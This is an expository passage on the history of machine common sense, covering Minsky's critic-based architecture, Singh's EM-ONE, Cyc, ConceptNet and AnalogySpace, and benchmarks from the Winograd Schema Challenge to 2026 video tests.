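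He argued that nobody yet knew how to carry out the idea, though he did not think it was unsound. In his view, these projects had made little progress because they began with inadequate schemes for learning. "You cannot teach algebra to a cat," he said. A human infant already has the equipment to think about why something worked or failed, and to change accordingly. Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham, compared a machine with no initial knowledge to a programming language that comes without any libraries.

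This argument rests on the failures of particular systems, so it did not rule out the possibility that a better learning scheme would succeed. The cat example shows that some built-in structure is necessary, but not how much, or whether that structure must include knowledge about the world.

Minsky objected that, besides knowledge about the world, the adult machine would need to know how to reason, learn, and notice its own mistakes. He and Singh concluded that neither approach was likely to work until someone had built an architecture, an overall organisation of the program, that supported many ways of doing these things.

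The participants agreed that no single technique, whether statistics, logic or neural networks, could handle a wide enough range of problems. Minsky had believed this since the late 1960s. *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) describes a robot that Minsky and Seymour Papert built with a camera and a mechanical hand to copy structures made of children's blocks. The robot could rarely make out an object's shape by vision alone and had to use knowledge about which objects were likely to be there. No single method worked well by itself, and the robot needed hundreds of small programs.

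There was less agreement on where to start. Singh proposed a simulated world in which several people play with blocks, since even that involves physical, social and psychological problems. Lenat preferred something like the house in the computer game *The Sims*, which has more kinds of objects. Others wanted to begin with a useful product such as a search engine. Ben Kuipers warned that most earlier projects had gone wrong this way, because someone always finds a set of tricks that is good enough for the product, and nobody learns anything general. Most eventually accepted the simulated world, although some pointed out that it too might require millions of pieces of knowledge.

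### Six levels of thinking

Minsky's design had six levels, each of which watches over those below. Singh, Minsky and Eslick (2004), in *Computing commonsense*, illustrate most of them with what might happen when someone smiles at you:

1. Reactive: you smile back.
2. Deliberative: you reason that the person means no harm, or perhaps recognises you.
3. Reflective: it turns out that you have never met, and you work out why you jumped to the wrong conclusion.
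4. Self-reflective: you decide that you are bad at remembering faces and should do something about it.
5. Self-conscious: you suspect that others think less of you for the mistake, and feel embarrassed.
6. Self-ideals: you judge your behaviour by standards that you took from people you admire.

The 2004 version differs slightly. It divides the reactive level into innate and learned reactions and leaves out self-ideals.

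Only some of the machine's resources are active at any moment. Minsky called each such combination a "way to think", a set of representations, knowledge and methods that suits one type of problem. The machine could use his causal-diversity matrix to choose its first way to think. It then relies on critics, which are processes that detect how the current way to think is failing and prompt a change. If reaching one goal has made another harder, a deliberative critic suggests trying them in the opposite order, which is an example of what Minsky called negative expertise. If a search has grown too large, a reflective critic calls for a method that produces fewer alternatives, and if the machine lacks knowledge, one self-reflective critic advises giving up and going to graduate school.

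Several critics may react at once and recommend different ways to think. In the simplest scheme, the machine adds up the support for each and switches to the one with the most. Suppose you have to move a piano. Thinking about strength suggests asking Bob, but thinking about places reminds you that he is out of town. You could then think about Bob's social life, since he may know someone else who can help.

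Switching would be slow if the machine had to describe the problem from scratch each time. To avoid this, Singh and Minsky proposed the "panalogy", short for parallel analogy, which keeps several representations of a situation up to date together. In one example, a robot plans a route on a map that takes it past another robot, Robbie. The panalogy passes this information to a separate set of social rules, one of which predicts a delay near anyone talkative. The robot can then look for another path before it sets off.

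At St. Thomas, some people asked why a machine should need so many reflective levels. Minsky replied that current theories explained so little that researchers should add parts to them, and could simplify later. Ashwin Ram and Larry Birnbaum made the more practical objection that everyone liked the architecture but nobody had said exactly what its components would be.

After the meeting Sloman proposed testing such a machine with a series of small scenarios of increasing difficulty. In each, the machine must do something and be able to talk about it. In the first, a person climbs a ladder already in place and fetches a box from a high shelf. Next the box is too far to one side, so the person has to climb down and move the ladder. Later someone asks the climber why he is going up. "To get the box" is a good answer, while "to get to the top of the ladder" is true but unhelpful. In another scenario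 the ladder is too short to reach at a safe angle, and a second person offers to hold the bottom. Towards the end the person builds a ladder, finds that the rungs are loose, and must refuse to climb it and explain why. In the last, he has to warn somebody else who is about to climb it, which requires knowing that people don't like being hurt.

These scenarios partly answered the complaint that Minsky had no test that could prove him wrong. A programmer could still write a special routine for each scenario, as Kuipers had feared with products, so Sloman wanted a large library of scenarios and asked that the machine cope with wide variations in each.

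### What Singh built

Singh's thesis describes EM-ONE, the first implementation of Minsky's design. Minsky supervised the thesis, and Sloman was one of its readers. Singh built the reactive, deliberative and reflective levels, and only discussed the other three.

Singh tested EM-ONE in a simulated world with realistic physics, where two one-armed robots, Green and Pink, built a table from sticks and a board. The program stored its knowledge as short stories about such robots, written in a formal notation, because Singh thought that stories show what a fact is useful for and are easier to write than rules with all their exceptions. One of its reactive critics looks for a difference between what a robot observes and the robot's goal. It then searches for a story in which a robot in the same position took an action and got the desired result, and proposes that action, substituting the objects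 now present. Deliberative critics use other stories to predict the action's result. Reflective critics use a record of which critics have run to find the source of a mistake.

In the test, Green tries to attach a leg to the table, fails because it has only one arm, and calls Pink. Pink, which was not watching, sees Green holding a stick, matches this to a story about taking a table apart, and starts to remove a leg. Green says "No!" A reflective critic searches the record and finds a story in which one robot misjudges another's goal because it did not see what the other was doing. Green repeats its attempt where Pink can see it. Pink now matches the action to a story about building a table and lifts the board, and Green puts the leg in.

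The robots did not follow a fixed list of movements, and their recovery from the misunderstanding is the kind of behaviour Minsky wanted. But this was the only detailed scenario, and Singh had developed the critics and stories to produce it. The simulator also supplied ready-made statements about what each robot could see, such as that Pink was holding a stick, so EM-ONE never had to interpret an image. Singh proposed ways to measure the value of the upper levels, such as switching them off and comparing the results, but left this to future work. The thesis therefore shows that the parts can work together in one scenario, but gives no evidence of how they would handle a problem Singh had not prepared for.

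EM-ONE left out much of the plan. Singh called the absence of panalogies the most glaring omission from what he had proposed to build. The program reasoned almost entirely from stories, although the architecture was meant to choose among statistics, logic, neural networks and other methods. It also did not use Cyc or any of the roughly 750,000 items that Open Mind had collected by then. Singh had considered Cyc's vocabulary but chose a much simpler one that newcomers could learn quickly. He later thought a subset of Cyc might have been better. He thought Cyc's main shortcoming was its lack of a reflective level. It contained knowledge about how people think but did not use it to correct its own reasoning.

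Singh also warned that adding more parts could make a system unmanageable. Erik Mueller, who had been at St. Thomas, had built a story-understanding program called ThoughtTreasure with about 100,000 items of knowledge and many representations and methods of reasoning. It eventually became too difficult to understand or improve. Singh hoped that reflective critics would help a program of that size find its own faults, but he expected a large society of critics to have its own instabilities, with too many reacting at some times and too few at others. EM-ONE was too small to test either idea.

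Singh planned a successor, EM-TWO, and a website where volunteers could write stories for it. He died in 2006, the same year Minsky published *The Emotion Machine*, which sets out the full architecture. In 2009 Minsky said that he had been unable to get support for a major project to build it. He blamed the influence over funding held by people who worked on statistics and logic or who wanted to solve low-level problems first.

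### Cyc after 2006

Cyc, by contrast, had money and kept growing. Cycorp gave researchers a larger free version in 2006, and the Cleveland Clinic used Cyc to let doctors query a database about heart and chest surgery in ordinary language. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes its use in finance. In one case, Cyc learned from an organisational chart that two people had sat next to each other several years earlier. It had a rule that people who sit next to each other know each other, and so it identified a possible case of insider dealing. Lenat had set out to collect this sort of commonsense knowledge, and an investigator could check every step of the reasoning.

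By 2017 Cyc's knowledge base had about 1.5 million terms and 24.5 million assertions. Later figures give about 30 million assertions, less than a third of the 100 million that Lenat had thought an adult's common sense might require. By then the work had taken about 2,000 person-years and cost about $200 million. Cycorp closed OpenCyc in 2017, complaining that people mistook this fragment of Cyc for the whole system.

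The machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos called Cyc a "catastrophic failure" in 2015 because it needed endless amounts of knowledge and could not develop by itself. Cyc had grown thirtyfold since the mid-1990s and still could not take over its own learning. Size was therefore probably not the only thing missing, though its defenders could reply that it had never reached the size Lenat wanted.

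In July 2023 Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed combining Cyc with language models. They argued that language models are fluent but produce statements that are plausible and not necessarily true, while Cyc can show the full chain of reasoning behind an answer and the source of each fact. Cyc could therefore reject a model's false statements, and the model could generate candidate assertions for Cyc, which might spare people from writing them by hand. Lenat died the following month. By 2025 Cyc had still not become the general intelligence he had hoped for, and in 2026 its latest listed stable release dated from November 2017.

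## From volunteers' sentences to language models, 2004 to 2026

Open Mind's sentences, unlike Cyc's assertions, still had to be converted into a form that programs could use. In 2004 Singh and his colleague Hugo Liu published ConceptNet, a semantic network built from those sentences.

### How sentences became links

A program compared each sentence with an ordered list of patterns, each belonging to one relation. *ConceptNet 3*, by Havasi, Speer and Alonso, describes the 2007 version, which had 21 basic relations. The pattern "____ is made of ____" produced a MadeOf link, and "____ is used for ____" produced a UsedFor link, so "A hammer is used for driving nails" would link the hammer to driving nails. Many patterns copied the website's templates, so sentences written with those templates converted reliably. With free text, the program also had to check that the words in each blank formed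 the right kind of phrase. If it could establish only that two ideas were connected, it recorded a vague link called ConceptuallyRelatedTo.

To match different wordings, the program dropped punctuation and minor words, reduced the other words to their stems and sorted the stems alphabetically. "An endangered species of plant" and "endangered plant species" therefore shared a node. This crude method handled some of the paraphrases for which REFORMULATOR had needed special rules. Each link also had a score, which rose when more volunteers entered the same fact. The highest-scoring link in English was "Dogs are a kind of animal", which 101 people had entered independently.

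*AnalogySpace* (Speer, Havasi and Lieberman, 2008) reported that ConceptNet had over 250,000 assertions. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) counted more than 21 million links among 8 million nodes. Volunteers contributed little to this growth, since 18.1 million of the links came from the online dictionary Wiktionary.

The links kept the ambiguity of the English. In *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, and Marcus pointed out that the node "cook" stood for a person in one link and an activity in another. Both "cook" and "cake" had UsedFor links to satisfying hunger, so a helpful robot might conclude that it should cook a person. They thought experts could repair such errors only at enormous cost.

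As with Aria, Singh's colleagues therefore chose uses that could tolerate errors. *Beating Common Sense into Interactive Applications*, by Lieberman, Liu and colleagues, describes a phone keyboard that completed "train st" as "train station", even if the user had never typed the phrase. When it could offer only one suggestion, it did about as well as the usual method, which picks the most frequent word.

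### Filling gaps by analogy

ConceptNet also had gaps wherever no volunteer had thought to enter a fact. Chklovski's Learner had filled some of them by comparing objects with the same properties, but it missed objects whose properties were only similar. AnalogySpace used linear algebra to find these similarities.

AnalogySpace began with a matrix, A, with a row for each concept and a column for each feature. In the simplest version, a cell holds 1 if the concept has the feature, −1 if a volunteer has denied it, and 0 if nothing is known. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, rewrites the matrix as a sum of components, A = UΣVᵀ. Each component has a set of weights on the concepts (a column of U), a set of weights on the features (a column of V) and a strength (a number in Σ, called a singular value). All the components together reproduce A exactly. AnalogySpace kept only the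 strongest, which together approximate A, and treated the new values in the cells that had held 0 as guesses.

Suppose volunteers have said that a dog is a pet and has fur, that a cat is a pet, and that a toaster is in the kitchen. The table shows each cell's value before and after the program reduces the matrix to two components.

| | pet | has fur | in kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 → 1.17 | 1 → 0.72 | 0 → 0 |
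| cat | 1 → 0.72 | 0 → 0.45 | 0 → 0 |
| toaster | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 |

The three singular values are about 1.62, 1 and 0.62. The strongest component describes what dogs and cats share. Cat and fur each have a weight of 0.53 in it, so it gives "cat has fur" a value of 1.62 × 0.53 × 0.53, or about 0.45. The second component contains only the toaster and the kitchen. The weakest records how the dog and cat entries differ, and contributes −0.45 to "cat has fur", which cancels the first component's value and produces the original 0. Dropping the weakest component leaves 0.45, a guess that cats have fur. "Cat in kitchen" stays at 0 because no component links the two. Dropping the component also lowers the value of a known fact, "dog has fur", from 1 to 0.72.

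With the real data, Speer and colleagues usually kept 50 or 100 components. The strongest one separated things people want, such as love and vacations, from things they don't, such as losing their keys. The program could also flag doubtful entries, including "Books taste good".

Forty students and recent graduates rated statements on a scale from −1 to 2. Volunteers' statements averaged 1.315, AnalogySpace's new ones 1.025, and random combinations −0.644. The sample favoured the program's most confident guesses, so the result is weaker evidence about the less confident ones. Minsky had argued that people retrieve relevant knowledge largely by analogy, but he had not explained how a machine could do it. AnalogySpace gave a working method for simple cases, but it could only recombine concepts and features that volunteers had supplied, and volunteers were adding new ones slowly.

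### Web authors as unwitting volunteers

Text on the web was growing much faster than Open Mind, but it had what researchers call reporting bias. People seldom write the obvious, so the amount of text about a fact is a poor guide to how common or important it is. In an example from Havasi and colleagues, someone who says "I bought groceries" is unlikely to add that he paid with money. Minsky had raised a similar objection to collecting common sense from the web.

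Lucy Vanderwende of Microsoft Research thought obvious facts were easier to find than this suggested. In *Volunteers Created the Web*, Vanderwende (2005) proposed treating people who write web pages as volunteers who had contributed common sense without meaning to. People often reveal a normal expectation when they mention an exception to it. The sentence "A bat is the only mammal that can truly fly" implies that most mammals don't fly, and a writer who says a burn "luckily didn't leave a scar" reveals that burns can leave scars. Her program used handwritten grammatical patterns to find such sentences and turn them into plain statements.

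In a first test, the program extracted statements from dictionary definitions, and one judge assessed 300 of them. The judge discarded 26% as garbage or nonstandard, compared with 19.6% of Open Mind's test sentences. The rest scored higher than the volunteers' sentences for truth but lower for generality, with statements such as "Some brown seeds are rich in veratrine."

Larger programs later extracted millions of facts from the web, but their coverage was lopsided. According to Davis and Marcus, Carnegie Mellon University's NELL had collected 9,047 instances of "amphibian" by June 2015 and none of "poem". They also argued that common sense includes a vast number of facts that people rarely mention or need. For example, a robot waiter should not serve wine in a glass with a dead cockroach in it, but people rarely write this down. *A Knowledge Hunting Framework for Common Sense Reasoning*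 (2018) expressed doubt that even billions of words would cover common sense well.

DARPA, the United States defence research agency, still regarded machine common sense as an unsolved problem in 2018. *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (Gunning, 2018), written for the agency, discussed two approaches. One system would learn from experience like a child, and the other would read the web like a research librarian.

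### The volunteers' data as training material

Neural networks gave the volunteers' data a new use. By the mid-2010s, programs commonly represented each word as a list of numbers, learned from the words that appeared around it in large collections of text. Words with similar meanings had similar numbers. Speer and colleagues adjusted such lists by moving each word's numbers closer to those of its neighbours in ConceptNet while keeping them close to their original values. The combined system correctly answered 56.1% of analogy questions in the style of the SAT, an American college entrance test. Its score was slightly below the average human test-taker's and higher than those of other systems that used such lists.

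ConceptNet also supplied material for tests. In *CommonsenseQA*, Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) aimed to write questions that a program could not answer by noticing which words often occur together. They took a concept from ConceptNet, such as "river", and three others with the same relation to it, such as "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley". For each of the three, paid workers wrote a question that it answered and the other two did not. One question asked where you can stand on a river to see water falling without getting wet. The answer is "bridge", although "waterfall" seems closer to the wording. The workers added two more wrong answers to each question, and other workers checked the questions.

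The method produced 12,247 questions. BERT-large, a language model from Google that the team trained further on some of the questions, answered 55.9% correctly, compared with 88.9% for people and 20% for random guessing.

*COMET* (Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) used commonsense assertions as training examples. The team took a language model already trained on text and trained it further on ConceptNet and on ATOMIC, a collection of everyday events with their causes and effects. Given a subject and a relation, the model had to complete the assertion. Human judges accepted up to 91.7% of its first answers for ConceptNet and 77.5% for ATOMIC, close to the quality of the human entries.

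*Conversational Multi-Hop Reasoning with Neural Commonsense Knowledge and Symbolic Logic Rules* (2021) shows how a program could use COMET as a knowledge base. When asked what has to happen before someone drinks coffee, the model could answer "pouring coffee". COMET held its knowledge in the numerical weights of its network, not in a searchable list of assertions. It could therefore answer questions about things no volunteer had described, but nobody could inspect or correct a single fact as they could in ConceptNet. Bosselut and colleagues attributed their success to knowledge the model had already picked up from text. The volunteers' assertions helped it express that knowledge as answers.

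### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Researchers needed a better test of whether a program had common sense, and in 2010 the AI researcher Hector Levesque proposed one based on an example from Terry Winograd, whose blocks program Minsky had praised. In the example, city councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they feared violence" or, in a second version, because "they advocated violence". "They" means the councillors in the first version and the demonstrators in the second. Only the verb changes, and it seemed that a program would need some knowledge of councils and protests to identify who "they" were.

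In a second example, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large or too small. As Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) recount in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque excluded pairs that simple word associations could solve. This rules out a sentence in which a racing car passes a school bus because "it" was going fast, since "racing car" and "fast" often appear together. The test used one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so guessing would score 50%, while people score about 95%.

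Davis wrote most of the sentences himself, at about three pairs an hour, and the standard collection never exceeded 285 sentences. Six programs entered the only formal contest, in 2016, which began with 60 simpler pronoun problems. The best program scored 58%. Most of the others used knowledge bases that contained only what the published examples required, and they did no better than chance on new problems.

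According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first better-than-chance result on the original sentences was 57.1%, in 2018. In May 2019, Vid Kocijan and his colleagues reached 72.5% with a language model. By November, another team had reached 90.1% with a model trained on thousands of similar problems written by paid workers.

Several people had predicted something like this, including the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who warned Davis by e-mail in 2011 that the challenge would attract clever tricks for one narrow kind of problem. Later researchers found that simple word associations could solve 13.6% of the sentences in a standard set of 273, despite Levesque's rule against such sentences. That is too few to explain a score of 90%. When other researchers changed the form of the task, the training and the scoring to prevent shortcuts, the models' results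 fell considerably.

### Current models on pictures and video

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites SimpleBench as a text test of common sense about space, time and social situations. Leading models scored well below people on it in 2024, but models have improved a great deal since. The paper's own test, from October 2026, uses pictures and short videos. Questions include whether a vehicle could fit between two parked cars and why a person stops running after a bus. Models must answer in their own words, so they can't succeed by ruling out wrong options.

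People answered 93.1% of the 522 questions correctly. The best of 25 models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%. On the videos alone, people scored 91.9% and GPT-6 Astra 51.1%. When the researchers removed the pictures and videos, the model's score fell to 6.6%, so it was not simply guessing from the wording.

The human score is high partly because the researchers kept only questions on which all their reviewers agreed. The gap is still large but shrinking quickly. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus scored 23.5%, 30.5% and 44.6%. Not every error shows a lack of common sense. Guo and colleagues traced 53% of the models' failures to misreading what was visible, such as an object's size or the direction it faced. Another 41% came from failing to infer something unseen, such as a person's motive or what had just happened. Such inferences are closer to what Minsky meant by common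 sense.

A model can also be about as accurate as people but give different answers. In *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied V-JEPA 2, a network that learns from video. After watching the start of a simulated scene, it had to predict whether two objects would touch. The model was right 73.2% of the time, and people were right 74.2% of the time. However, the model's majority answer over eight training runs differed from the human majority in 26.4% of the scenes, while two groups of people differed in only 4.8%. The model did better with linked objects and worse with falling dominoes, where one event sets off the next.

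Li and colleagues suggest that the model relied on regularities in the visible scene, whereas people imagined what would happen next. The evidence is indirect. The model and people disagreed in fewer scenes than the roughly 39% expected if their mistakes had been unrelated, so they had some difficulties in common.

Test designers have since returned to Levesque's idea of near-identical pairs. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) describes pairs of similar videos that share a question but have opposite answers. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly, which makes surface cues much less useful.

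### What the results mean for Minsky's argument

Minsky had expected little cleverness from systems that store all their knowledge as numbers, or from baby machines, which he thought had failed to develop new representations. A language model starts with random weights and no facts about the world, and gets most of its knowledge by predicting text. This general method produced much broader competence than Open Mind or Cyc had. The model also develops its own internal representations as it learns. However, it learns from vast amounts of adult writing, so its success does not show that a machine could learn as a child does.

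Volunteers' sentences can't account for much of this. Kocijan and colleagues mention models trained on half a trillion words. A million Open Mind sentences of ten words each would make up 0.002% of that. The knowledge that people supposedly never write down must have been in ordinary text, spread across many indirect mentions of the kind Vanderwende collected.

Davis and Marcus, two of Kocijan's co-authors, did not accept that the models had acquired common sense. They argued that a person who knows why a trophy won't fit in a suitcase can use the same knowledge to pack a box, follow a story or program a robot, while a model trained to resolve pronouns may use it only for pronouns. In their view, the test's designers had wrongly assumed that a machine would have to solve the problem as people do. They recommended longer tasks with free-form answers, or new tasks that a machine must carry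 out from spoken or written instructions.

This objection is strongest against the systems of 2019, which had been trained on the type of problem in the test. Kocijan and colleagues themselves noted that the study in which scores fell had not covered newer models trained without such examples. They also thought language models could probably solve similar problems on subjects missing from the collection. Humanity's Sixth Sense requires free-form answers, as they had recommended, and GPT-6 Astra got more than half of the questions right. That result is hard to explain as a trick for one narrow task, though a person who missed nearly half of such questions would seem to lack common sense.

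A defender of the models could add that a machine may understand something differently from people. Minsky would have had to agree, since he held that there are several ways to understand even the number three. But he also wanted a machine to switch between ways of understanding, and a single test score does not measure that ability.

Developers now often give a language model tools such as search engines and calculators, a memory that lasts between sessions, and other models that plan or check its work. Some people compare these systems to Minsky's designs. A model that finds errors in another's plan works like a critic in those designs, and using a calculator fits the view at the St. Thomas symposium that no single technique would be enough. Lenat and Marcus's proposal to have Cyc check a model's statements also combines techniques.

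The resemblance is only partial. Cooperating models are often copies of the same network and store their knowledge in the same form, whereas Minsky wanted parts that represented a problem in different ways. Copies are also likely to miss the same errors, which makes them weaker critics of one another. In Guo and colleagues' test, tools that let models manipulate the images narrowed but did not close the gap between models and people.
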